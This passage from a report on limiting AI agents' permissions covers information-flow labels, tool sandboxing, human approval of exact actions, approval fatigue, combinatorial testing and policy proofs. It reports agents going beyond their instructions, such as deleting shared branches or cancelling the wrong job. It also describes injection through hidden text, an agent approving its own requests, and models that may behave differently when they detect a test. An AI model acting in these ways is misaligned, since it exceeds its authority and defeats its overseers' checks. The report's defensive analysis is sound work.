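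Iyer and Suresh Babu show that the guarantee also fails if outside text can set an authorizing fact. Their benchmark treats reading a file as establishing approval to delete it, on the assumption that the approval comes from verified data or the user and not from the file's text. In a real shop, reading an order is poor evidence that anyone approved a refund on it. Hiding tools also doesn't restrict the arguments of a tool the agent is allowed to see, so the refund rule would still be needed.

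### Labels on data and tools

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to track where an agent's information came from. It uses mandatory access control, in which labels and rules fixed for the whole system determine what is allowed. Every tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are private and trustworthy. As the agent works, SEAgent graphs how information passes between tools, databases and agents, and it searches this graph for forbidden paths before each tool call. One rule forbids any path from unverified outside data to a tool that writes or executes and has more than low sensitivity. Another forbids any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool, even through a trusted agent, which blocks confused deputy attacks between agents.

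On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On a second benchmark, they succeeded up to 80% of the time against the unprotected agent and again never against SEAgent. These figures aren't comparable with Sapien's, because Ji and colleagues counted attacks that worked on a real model, whereas Tiffany and colleagues counted any attack that the policy left possible.

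It is harder to judge how much the labels and rules reduce task success, because Ji and colleagues measured this on a different benchmark from the attacks. On that benchmark, the software wrongly flagged two harmless tasks, both because someone had labelled Wikipedia as unverified. In one version of the test, the share of correct tool calls fell only from 73% to 68% on average, but from 74% to 50% in tasks with two tools. In their tests with several cooperating agents, they turned the labels and rules off and measured only speed and task success, so those tests don't show how the rules affect either.

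If customers write by email and the refund agent reads their messages through a tool, the rule would refuse every refund, because the messages are unverified outside data and issuing a refund is a sensitive write. The shop could instead have the software ask a person, or let the agent pass on only an order number that the order system then verifies.

Two of SEAgent's design choices also weaken it as a fixed permission ceiling. It allows any action that matches no rule, which violates the principle of fail-safe defaults. When it asks a user about a path, the user can choose to always allow that path, which adds an exception that overrides the original rule.

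### Tools that do more than they describe

All of these methods assume that a tool does what its description says. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this assumption is unsafe, using a tool whose description mentions only writing a file. Its code also passes the tool's name and the size of the new text to a module that logs usage statistics. Anyone who sets permissions from the description would unknowingly allow the logging too.

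The Brown University researchers combine code analysis with sandboxing. Before anyone uses the tool, a program analyses its code and lists every kind of effect it could have, such as writing files or opening network connections. But the analysis can't determine which file a particular call will name, so on its own it would have to reject many harmless tools. The tool's developer therefore wraps each effect in a small sandbox, software that checks the actual file or address just before the effect happens. The analysis then confirms that the developer hasn't left out a sandbox or tampered with its settings. When the agent requests a call, software on the user's side compares the tool's list of effects with the policy and sends the sandboxes their limits for that call.

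The shop's refund tool could then contact only the payment service, even if its description is incomplete. The evidence so far is a prototype on one real tool server. A remote server would also have to prove that it runs the analyzed code.

### Policies that follow the task and limits that never move

Hong and colleagues and Tiffany and colleagues disagree about whether an agent should have fixed rules for all its tasks or a policy written by a model for each one. Hong and colleagues prefer fixed rules. They argue that with a policy for each task, either users must write precise rules for every request, which is impractical, or a model writes them, and the protection again depends on a model. Tiffany and colleagues answer that a fixed rule for a general-purpose agent can forbid almost nothing, since such an agent may legitimately have to do nearly anything. They accept that a model may write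 a poor policy, but argue that writing one is easier than acting as the agent. The policy-writing model translates a single request and sees no outside text, whereas the agent makes dozens of decisions while reading material from strangers.

Their results partly support this. Of the attacks that Sapien left possible, only 2% on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon were due to a policy that could have been tighter in the same policy language. But these figures count only errors that helped an attack in the test, so they miss loose policies that no attack exploited.

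The two groups are partly discussing different kinds of agents. Hong and colleagues examined 80 safety and security benchmarks, and only five include checkable rules for the agent as a whole, all for domain-specific agents. Their argument is convincing for an airline's or a shop's agent, but nobody has produced the fixed list of rules that a personal assistant would need if it both books trips and edits contracts.

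A fixed rule can also follow the task more closely than its critics suggest if it refers to data. The rule "Refund no more than the order's price, to the card that paid, on an order belonging to the signed-in customer" allows a $60 refund for the lamp and a $35 refund for a kettle, without a model writing a new rule for each customer. This works where a trusted record shows what the person is entitled to, as with orders, tickets and bank accounts, but no such record exists for an instruction like "reply to the people who matter".

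Fixed rules for high-consequence actions are easier to verify. Testers can show that a fixed rule works in every context, but a policy that a model has just written has no test history. They can test the software that enforces such policies, but not each policy before use. So a policy written for one task may add restrictions to a high-consequence action, but it shouldn't be the action's only restriction.

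### A fixed ceiling with narrower grants beneath it

This suggests combining the two, with a fixed ceiling and task-level grants that can only narrow it. Parkinson and colleagues design their system this way. The agent always holds a small set of permissions and can borrow from a wider set for a task, but no budget or approval can raise the ceiling. Nobody has yet measured how well such a combination performs, but the refund agent example shows which errors each part would catch.

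- The agent requests a $900 refund. The ceiling of $500 per order stops it, even if the task's policy is badly written.
- The agent refunds the right amount on the wrong customer's order. The ceiling lets this through, but a grant limited to order 48213 does not.
- The model that writes the grant omits the order number. The agent can now refund other orders, though never more than $500 or the price of each.
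- The customer lies about the lamp being broken. Neither part notices.

In the third case, narrowing the grant greatly reduces the possible loss. Suppose the shop has 400,000 past orders averaging $60. With only a ceiling per order, a faulty nightly job could in principle refund all of them, at a cost of $24 million. Limiting the grant to the 3,000 parcels returned today reduces the worst case to about $180,000. If that limit fails, the worst case is $24 million again, so the ceiling should also cap the total refunded each night.

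Customers complain about missing refunds, so the shop can start the refund agent with narrow grants and widen them when complaints show they are too narrow, as long as the grants stay below the ceiling.

However, a badly chosen ceiling can make an agent useless. The ceiling in Parkinson and colleagues' example forbids any session from combining untrusted input, private data and the ability to make external changes. The chat assistant needs all three to do its job, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Parkinson and colleagues would handle such cases by having the owner approve each exception, or by passing cleaned-up information to a separate session. For an agent with one known job, a ceiling that limits the amount and the payee fits better.

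Their guarantees also rest on the demanding assumption that every route by which the agent can act passes through the software that issues its permissions. They note that keys stored inside tools can break this assumption. The token that the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file also breaks it, and no budget or expiry time would have applied to that token.

### What official guidance asks

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) came out of a meeting of scientists, companies and government institutes that Singapore organised in May. It sets non-binding research priorities. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles for managing their risks, starting with least privilege.

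The report divides the work of limiting agents' permissions between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Developers can't enforce least privilege when others run the agent on their own machines, as happens with open-source agents. The report's examples address this gap. Anthropic advises customers to run computer-use agents in a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges. Huawei Cloud warns users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, against granting permissions with one click to save time. A Chinese government-affiliated academy and Tencent Cloud ask deployers to set a security baseline, including least privilege, before deploying an agent.

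The report recommends keeping permissions small and giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that state what they permit, expire, and can't be passed on by the agent. Deployers should recheck these credentials when the underlying model changes. Cloud providers should bind each credential to the environment it was issued for, as Google Cloud already does, so that a stolen one fails elsewhere. This would have stopped the shop's live payment key from working after an engineer copied it onto the test machine.

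The deployer still has to decide what happens when an agent keeps running after the person who authorized it has signed out. The report recommends a clear policy on whether the agent's credentials expire, pass to someone else or need fresh authorization. The shop's nightly job is one such agent, so the shop has to decide which employee is responsible for its refunds.

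## Human approval of high-consequence actions

Even narrow permissions can't prevent an agent from refunding a customer who lies about a broken lamp, because no record shows whether the lamp was broken. Operators often handle such cases by having a person decide before the agent acts. The value of this approval depends on which actions require it, what the reviewer sees and what the approval covers.

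Whether an action needs human approval usually depends on how serious it is. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system where a language model decides whether each action needs approval. Its instructions require approval for anything irreversible, harmful or consequential, such as submitting a form or making a purchase, and tell the model to ask when unsure. A model can misjudge an action, whereas ordinary code can apply the shop's $200 rule exactly.

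Reviewers often see too little to judge the request. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. Even seeing the exact action may not be enough. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but several steps earlier the agent had filled the file with the raw invoice rows. To catch this, the reviewer needs to see the user's original restriction and where the file's contents came from.

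### Binding a "yes" to one action

UT Austin's lecture on authorization describes a sequence of steps that ties an approval to one exact action. For example, a customer might ask the chat assistant for a $300 refund on a coffee machine, which the employee on call would have to approve.

1. **Prepare.** The agent proposes the refund, and ordinary software writes out the order number, the amount and the card that will receive the money. No money moves yet.
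2. **Fix the details.** The software computes a digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes. It also stores the conditions that must still hold later, such as that nobody has refunded the order.
3. **Ask.** The software shows the employee the stored details. The employee's approval applies only to that digest, works once and expires, after 15 minutes in UT Austin's example.
4. **Recheck.** Just before payment, the software confirms that the digest and the stored conditions still match.
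5. **Execute once.** If the payment service's reply gets lost, the software repeats the request under the same number, and the service returns the original result instead of paying again.
6. **Record.** The software logs who approved what and confirms with the payment service that the refund went through, because the agent's own report isn't evidence.

If a colleague refunds $100 by phone while the employee is deciding, the recheck fails. The software must then prepare a new request for $200 for the employee to approve or reject.

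Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* that European payment rules require the code authorizing a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. For agents, they propose that an approval protects an action only if the approval is tied to exactly the action that runs and can't be produced by someone who has taken control of the agent. They audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs agents. They could measure whether approvals were tied to the exact action in eight, and in four of those the action could change after approval.

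The source of the description shown to the approver also matters. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers of harmful requests. The models caught 30% of these requests when they read the agent's own description, and 98% when trusted software wrote the description from the actual call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. These results show how much a misleading description can hide, but not how well human approvers would do.

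### How a vague approval becomes broad authority

Suppose a fault has charged some customers twice, and the employee approves a task called "fix the refunds". The request doesn't specify any orders, amounts or cards, so the agent chooses them as it works, within the limits of its credential. In the nightly job, it could refund every parcel returned that day, about $180,000 in total. An exact request would list the orders and the amount due on each, for example 212 orders totaling $12,720. The employee would approve the list with one click, and the approval would not cover any other order.

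Anthropic has seen agents make this mistake with ordinary instructions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code repository). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been someone else's.

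Automated reviewers also misjudge consent. Auto mode's reviewing model let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said, or an earlier approval of a similar action, for permission. The sample is small, but it suggests that software should check for approval of the exact action rather than infer it from the conversation.

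### Why 93% approval is not a miss rate

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more, an effect called approval fatigue. Anthropic responded with a sandbox that lets the agent work freely in its own folder but blocks network access by default. The sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%. By August 2026, the approval rate had reached 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

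An approval rate can't show how many harmful requests users let through, because most requests may have been fine. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful requests that users approve (the miss rate), and *b* the share of harmless requests that they approve, then

approval rate = *h* × *m* + (1 − *h*) × *b*

When harmful requests are rare, the approval rate barely depends on how many of them reviewers catch. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and users approve 93% of the harmless ones. Their overall approval rate would be 92.9% if they caught every harmful request and 93.0% if they caught none. A high approval rate is also compatible with good detection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent approved about 99% of real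 requests but denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached.

Users' own reports provide better evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.

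### Experiments on what reviewers miss

To measure a miss rate, researchers have to plant requests they know are harmful among ordinary ones and count how many of the planted requests the reviewers approve. They also have to count refusals of harmless requests, since a reviewer could avoid every miss by refusing everything. The planted requests should be rare, as harmful requests are in real work, and the reviewers shouldn't know what the test is for.

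Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers comes closest to this. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a developer's online game in which players made 409,000 decisions against the clock. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, using one of four displays. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond the task. Some decided on every action, while others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action.

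| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted per session | 86% |
| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 33% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 39% | 40% |
| Yan, asked only under their own "ask" rules | Varied with the rules | 67% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 55% |
| The same, exact action | 50% | 43% |
| The same, with the user's restriction and a full log | 50% | 33% |
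| The same, with the combined consequence stated | 50% | 24% |

Reviewers did worst in the one experiment where bad requests were rare, which is consistent with approval fatigue, but the experiments differ in other ways too. The game's players knew they were looking for threats, whereas Anthropic's testers knew only that someone was evaluating them. There is more direct evidence of fatigue within Anthropic's study, where testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic published the study to support a product that replaces manual approval, so the 86% miss rate may be higher than a careful engineer's would be on a live system. The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but wants more independent confirmation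 of Anthropic's related claims about resistance to planted instructions.

Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that better displays help reviewers. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further improvement from the full log to a statement of the combined consequence could be due to chance, since each display had only 20 reviewers. With the most informative display, the median decision time also rose from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of harmless requests fell from 92% to 86%. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find agents' errors faster, but it made them more confident without making them meaningfully more accurate.

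Yan's actions were outside the task but not always harmful. For example, 88% of the people asked about every action approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. The two groups are also not perfectly comparable, because people with their own rules saw only the actions those rules referred to them. Still, they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They felt no less in control than the others, although their agents took more unrequested actions.

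People may also disagree about which actions are bad. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged whether 125 agent actions were too risky to run automatically. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A miss rate is therefore most informative when nearly everyone would refuse the planted requests.

### Why approval does not carry over between contexts

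An approval step in the chat can't check a nightly job's actions, because nobody is there to respond. UT Austin warns against treating an operator's absence as permission. In Claude Code's auto mode, an unattended run ends after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total, since it has nobody to ask.

Settings can let an agent act without human approval even when a person is present. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. It also found that 43% of active command-line users had written rules that allow a general-purpose interpreter, which lets the agent run almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of OpenAI staff doing the same. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 80 of the 290 reports it examined partly to users who had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds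 of prompts in a session.

A sub-agent may act on an approval that nobody gave. Its instructions come from the main agent but appear where a user's message would be, so a check that reads only the sub-agent's conversation would treat the main agent's idea as the user's order. Anthropic checks the task when the main agent hands it over, while the software can still distinguish the user's orders from the main agent's ideas. The shop could instead have the sub-agent pass on the approval record, with its digest, so that a claim such as "the employee has agreed" would not be enough to authorize the action.

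An agent can approve its own actions if it controls the browser that displays the approve button or can write to the chat where the employee answers "yes". Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* recommends that risky requests require something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a cryptographic login stored on a person's device). Kodathala and colleagues point out that a passkey on the agent's own machine wouldn't be independent of the agent.

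The payment service can close all of these gaps by refusing, in every context, any refund above $200 that lacks a valid approval for that exact refund.

### A person always in the loop, or tight privileges

At a Washington conference on October 21, 2026, US officials disagreed about how involved people should stay in AI agents' work (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He preferred to give agents minimal privileges, monitor them continuously and have them report back to staff.

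Their positions differ mainly on whether a person decides before the action or reviews it afterwards. Later review is enough for an edit that staff can undo, but too late if the agent has deleted the only copy of a record. Under Phogat's position, 3,000 refunds at 33 seconds each would take one employee nearly 28 hours, and the experiments suggest that the employee would stop reading long before the end. Rojas's position depends on the privileges being as narrow as the agency believes, and the owner of the PocketOS token was badly wrong about how narrow its privileges were.

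The middle course is to require human approval only for the most serious actions. TechInformed reports that guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies requires approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Singapore's framework for AI agents, published by its regulator IMDA, also reserves human approval for significant checkpoints. If 1% of the shop's refunds exceed $200 and only those need approval, the employee has 30 to review, which takes about 17 minutes.

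Automated review can cover part of the rest. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 14%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Neither human nor automated review replaces the permission ceiling, since no person sees refunds below $200.

Nobody has yet tested whether people read carefully when they get only a few exact requests. Claude Code users do reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, but they may reject a plan merely because another approach seems better. IMDA asks for regular audits of whether human oversight still works. One way to do this, suggested in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, is to plant errors from time to time and track whether reviewers catch them. The shop could plant a $300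 refund for its fictitious customer, whose refunds go to the company's own card, so the company would lose no money if a reviewer missed it.

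## Verifying permissions across many configurations

A context-invariant check requires evidence from every context in which the agent could take the action. One objection is that nobody has time to test them all, because each new setting multiplies the number of contexts. Six settings are enough to produce a long list of contexts for the shop's refund agent, which now also helps the bookkeepers.

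| Setting | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Customer chat, nightly job, model under test, bookkeeping | 4 |
| Permission mode | Large refunds wait for approval, listed tools run, all prompts off | 3 |
| Credential source | Customer's token, service account, key stored on the machine | 3 |
| Environment | Live system, staging copy, test machine | 3 |
| Person present | Yes, no | 2 |
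| Called by another agent | Yes, no | 2 |

Multiplying the last column gives 432 contexts, and ten more on/off settings would make it 442,368.

How much of a problem this is depends on what the shop wants to test. Code that compares a refund with a $500 limit gives the same answer every time, so each context needs only three requests, for amounts just below, at and just above the limit. A script that can set up all 432 contexts would send the 1,296 requests in about 22 minutes at one per second. A language model's output varies from run to run and with the text it reads, so finding out what the agent will attempt takes far more work.

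### Trials of the agent's behaviour

Suppose testers run 3,000 trials in one context and the agent never attempts a refund it shouldn't. If its true violation rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no violations would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate in that context is no higher than about 0.1%. For *n* trials without a violation, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

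An error rate of 0.1% still allows three wrong refunds a night in a job that issues 3,000 a night. Showing that the rate is at most one wrong refund a year would take about 3.3 million trials with no wrong refunds.

Running 3,000 trials in each of the 432 contexts takes 1,296,000 trials, or 900 days on one machine if each trial lasts a minute. Even then, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all 432 bounds at once, the testers would need about 9,100 trials per context, or 3.9 million in total. Running only a few trials per context is a poor substitute. If the agent never misbehaves in seven trials per context, 3,024 in total, the testers can bound its average rate of misbehavior across contexts at 0.1%, but they would have a 48% chance of missing a context in which it misbehaves one time in ten.

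Counting violations requires a definite rule, which most agent benchmarks lack. In the review by Hong and colleagues, 61% of benchmarks had no stated safety or security requirements, and another 24% had only general goals.

A larger problem is that the trials may not resemble live use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves how far this can mislead testers who see only a model's outputs. Let ε be the probability that a test input triggers unsafe behaviour, δ the probability that a live input does, *L* the extra harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and *m* the number of tests. For a pair of models, one safe and one unsafe, any method of estimating the live risk has an average error on at least one of them of at least

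(δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose the model always mishandles a returns form that appears in one in 100,000 test cases but one in five real parcels. After 3,000 tests, there is a 97% chance that the form has not appeared, in which case the unsafe model's test record is identical to a safe model's. With *L* at 1, the estimate is off by at least 4.9 percentage points on average for one of the two models. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help if the triggers are scattered at random, because every attempt has the same small chance of hitting one.

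These are worst cases because Srivastava assumes that the unsafe model behaves exactly like the safe one except on the triggering inputs, and that testers can't guess what those inputs are. Testers can often guess them. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car has hardly ever driven in snow, so its testers could try it there. The shop can likewise replay last month's parcels instead of inventing test cases.

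Clues that a run is only a test are harder to check for than other triggers. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that behavioural tests alone cannot rule out that a model responds to such clues.

### Testing combinations of settings

Testers of ordinary software reduce the number of tests by making each one cover many combinations of settings. For the refund agent, covering every pair of values takes at least 12 tests, because role and permission mode alone form 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. These twelve are enough:

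| Role | Permission mode | Credential | Environment | Person present | Called by agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Approval | Customer's token | Live | Yes | No |
| Chat | Listed tools | Service account | Staging | Yes | Yes |
| Chat | Prompts off | Stored key | Test | No | Yes |
| Nightly job | Approval | Service account | Test | Yes | Yes |
| Nightly job | Listed tools | Stored key | Live | No | No |
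| Nightly job | Prompts off | Customer's token | Staging | Yes | Yes |
| Model under test | Approval | Stored key | Staging | No | Yes |
| Model under test | Listed tools | Customer's token | Test | Yes | Yes |
| Model under test | Prompts off | Service account | Live | Yes | No |
| Bookkeeping | Approval | Customer's token | Staging | No | No |
| Bookkeeping | Listed tools | Service account | Live | No | Yes |
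| Bookkeeping | Prompts off | Stored key | Test | Yes | No |

The set never gives the model under test a stored key while the prompts are off, so it would miss a fault that needs all three conditions. Covering every triple takes at least 36 tests, every group of four at least 108, and every group of five at least 216. Covering every group of six requires testing all 432 contexts.

Some combinations look impossible, such as a nightly job with a customer's token. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example in which two of 36 combinations are invalid, and a combinatorial test suite leaves such combinations out. When testing permissions, the shop should leave out a combination only if something actually prevents it. Combinations that merely go against the shop's intentions are among the most useful to test, because the shop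 has probably never planned for them.

The case for testing only small groups of conditions together is based on records of past software failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data, counting how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. For example, a microwave oven that fails only at high power with the timer set to 20 minutes needs two conditions to fail. They compared their results with earlier studies of other software, and found no failure in any of the data that needed more than six conditions.

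Testing only pairs often found most faults, but not always. Among 109 medical-device recalls with enough detail, testing every pair would have detected 97% of the faults. In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, testing pairs found more than 80% of the plan-correctness faults, but only about half of the engine and interface faults.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, has continued this research. Its *Our Research Program* gives the same limit of six across thousands of failure reports. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering groups of four to six, but notes that this can't guarantee finding every defect.

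The software that enforces an agent's permissions is ordinary software, and the faults described so far look simple. Any test of a $300 refund in the nightly job would have exposed the missing $200 rule. The stray live key requires two conditions, a stored key and a test machine. *Better Safe Than Sorry! Automated Identification of Functionality-Breaking Security-Configuration Rules* (2023) applies the same method to security settings to find which rules in a security guide stop a system from working. So it is reasonable to expect that testing small groups of settings together will reveal most faults in the enforcement software, though nobody has collected failure records comparable to NASA's for agent harnesses.

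The result probably doesn't extend to the agent's own behaviour. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and their argument assumes inputs with a small set of distinct values. An agent's run is a long sequence of events, its input is mostly free text, and its behaviour varies between runs. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 broke an old rule in 12.4% of runs when the history was long and nobody had restated the rule. Tests covering every pair of conditions would include that combination, but a single run of it would have had an 88% chance of passing. Testers would need 23 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation.

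Researchers are adapting these ideas to language models. *STELLAR* (2026), a framework for testing language-model applications, uses combinations of four features as a baseline. In *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), a language model lists unsafe chains of tool calls of different lengths, varying the user's role and the business setting, and then turns each chain into a test. This covers situations that a table of settings can't express, but the model may miss some dangerous chains.

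### Proofs about the policy

A test covers only the requests that somebody tried, whereas a proof about a policy can cover every request that anyone could make. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, the tool that AWS uses to produce such proofs. It translates a policy into a logical formula about who is asking, what they want to do and to which resource. The formula is true for a request if at least one "allow" statement matches it and no "deny" statement does. To show that policy X grants nothing beyond policy Y, an automated solver searches for a request that satisfies

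X ∧ ¬Y

that is, one that X allows and Y doesn't. If the solver finds one, it reports it as a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the guarantee covers all possible requests.

In their example, a university course's access policy lets everyone read the course files but denies students the exam answers. The policy seems to protect the answers, but it also lets anyone, including people with no connection to the course, read the class roster. Comparing it with a stricter policy reveals this, while a test that only logged in as a student and asked for the answers would not.

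The shop could use a solver to check its nightly job's policy against the ceiling. The policy allows refunds of any size on parcels returned that day, while the ceiling allows at most $500 and never more than the order's price. The solver might first return a $900 refund as a counterexample. If the shop adds the $500 limit to the policy and runs the solver again, it might return a $450 refund on a $60 lamp. Once the shop adds the price limit too, the solver finds no counterexample, which proves that the policy stays within the ceiling. The shop needs one proof for each different policy, so 432 contexts that share five policies need five proofs.

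Such checks are fast enough to run on every policy change. Zelkova solves 99% of real queries in under 160 milliseconds, although the general problem has worst cases that are thought to be impractical to solve. The designers of Cedar, another permission policy language, deliberately limited what it can express. According to *Cedar* (2024), this guarantees that the question put to the solver always has a computable answer and that the translation is exact. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes using this analysis to prove that two sets of policies authorize exactly the same requests, for instance after someone rewrites one for clarity. The same kind of comparison can show whether a change widens an agent's permissions, which matters in systems such as Progent, where widening needs approval.

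Some rules are hard to enforce with a limited language. Cedar, for example, decides each request separately, without memory of earlier ones (*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, 2026), so it is a poor fit for rules about the order of actions. A rule such as "look up the order before refunding it" needs other software to keep track of what the agent has done. *FAVA* (2026) tracks actions in a graph much like SEAgent's, but uses a solver to check the graph for forbidden paths.

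### What a policy proof leaves out

A proof also depends on an accurate description of how the service combines its policies. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a role named Ace, in one company account, asks to read a photo store in another. AWS allows the request because the store's policy grants access to Ace's whole account and Ace's own policy allows reading the store. An operator who analysed the two policies separately would find that the store's policy never mentions Ace, and might wrongly conclude that Ace can't read the photos.

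Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled the whole decision process. They checked the model against the real engine on about 1,500 generated test cases, which combined different types of policy with different verdicts, and the two agreed every time. Their confidence in the proofs rests partly on this combination testing. The tests also revealed two situations that AWS's public documentation had failed to capture, one involving permissions boundaries. A tool at Amazon now uses the model to check that changes to organisation-wide permission ceilings allow nothing forbidden and block nothing that an application needs before they take effect.

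Even a perfect model covers only requests that go through the policy, so a proof about the refund tool doesn't rule out refunds obtained by editing order records. A proof about the domain permissions that PocketOS intended its token to have would have been true but useless, because the token allowed much more. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of agent instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness, so a proof about the harness's policy would not cover those rules.

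The facts that a policy refers to must also be true, and some can become inaccurate while the agent works. Long-running agents condense their notes into a persistent memory. Shah and Kathrotia report that, in an experiment, this process kept a claim but lost the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. A supplier's unverified note about a customer's refund could then look like an established fact. Storing an authority label with each memory eliminated the unauthorized actions that this loss had caused.

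### Permissions that can change

Solvers answer questions about a policy as it stands. It is much harder to determine whether an agent could ever obtain a permission through a series of changes that the rules allow, such as creating an account, giving it a role and then using it. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can answer this for every system. They modelled permissions as a table of users and objects, like Anderson's, with commands that change the table when certain entries are present. Because the commands can keep adding rows and columns, they can simulate any computer program and be arranged to leak a permission exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore also predict whether any program will stop, which is known to be impossible.

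An algorithm can always answer the question in a system where each command makes only one elementary change to the table, or where nobody can create new users or objects. In the second case, the number of possible tables is finite, although searching them may take impractically long. The simplest restriction for an agent is to give it no command that changes permissions. The agent then can't alter its own row, and a proof about its policy remains valid until someone else edits the table. If an agent's job requires creating accounts, the shop can limit the agent to a few fixed account types whose permissions the shop has already checked.

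### Permissions combined across agents

Checking each agent separately can miss what several agents can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) maps which agents can influence which others. An agent can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. To keep the map manageable, Parisel includes only links between permissions that are far enough apart in the organisation, or sensitive enough, to pass a threshold set by the security team. An agent's effective permissions are its own plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others.

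Suppose one of the shop's agents inspects customers' photos and writes "damaged" or "undamaged" in the order record, and the refund agent reads the record before paying. The inspecting agent has no refund tool, but its effective permissions include refunds. A customer who misleads it with text hidden in a photo can get a refund, even though neither agent exceeds its own permissions.

Parisel's worked example includes a pair of agents. One writes the evidence for a request, and the other reads that evidence and decides whether to grant the first agent access. Both stay within the example's limit on how widely a single agent's permissions may range, but the first can influence a decision that benefits it. Parisel's method flags the pair for review.

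Checking many agents takes little computation. With *n* agents holding at most *m* permissions each, the method compares at most *n*(*n* − 1)*m*² pairs. For 20 agents with 50 permissions each, a computer can make the 950,000 comparisons in seconds. It is harder to supply accurate inputs, including which approvals unlock which resources and which agents may influence each other. The method ignores time and the order of events, so it may flag links that no real workflow uses. It also treats reading and deleting the same file as equally close. Parisel tested it only on an invented company, so its false alarm rate in practice is unknown.

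Direct delegation is easier to check, because ordinary code can compare a sub-agent's permissions with its delegator's, as Shah and Kathrotia point out.

### A probe before each run

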